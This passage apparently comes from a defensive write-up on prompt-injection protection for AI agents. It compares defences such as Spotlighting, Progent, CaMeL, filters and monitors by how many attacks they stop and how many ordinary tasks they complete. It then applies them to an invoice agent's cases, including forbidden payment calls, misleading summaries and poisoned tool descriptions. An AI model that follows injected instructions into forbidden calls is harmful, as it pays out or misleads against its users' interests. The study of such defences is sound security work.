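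A few pairings of defences were tested, but only against static attacks. Spotlighting with Progent stopped every attack but completed 35% of ordinary tasks. CaMeL alone also stopped every attack and completed 30%, so adding a filter could not have reduced the number of successful attacks in that test. A filter could still help against attacks that CaMeL's policies permit, such as those that produce a misleading summary.

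For the invoice agent, a trained model and a filter would reduce how often case A leads to a forbidden call, and a monitor would block the calls that remain. In case C, a filter that reads tool descriptions could protect a planner that has to rely on them. In case B, almost all the protection still comes from the rule about who may be paid.
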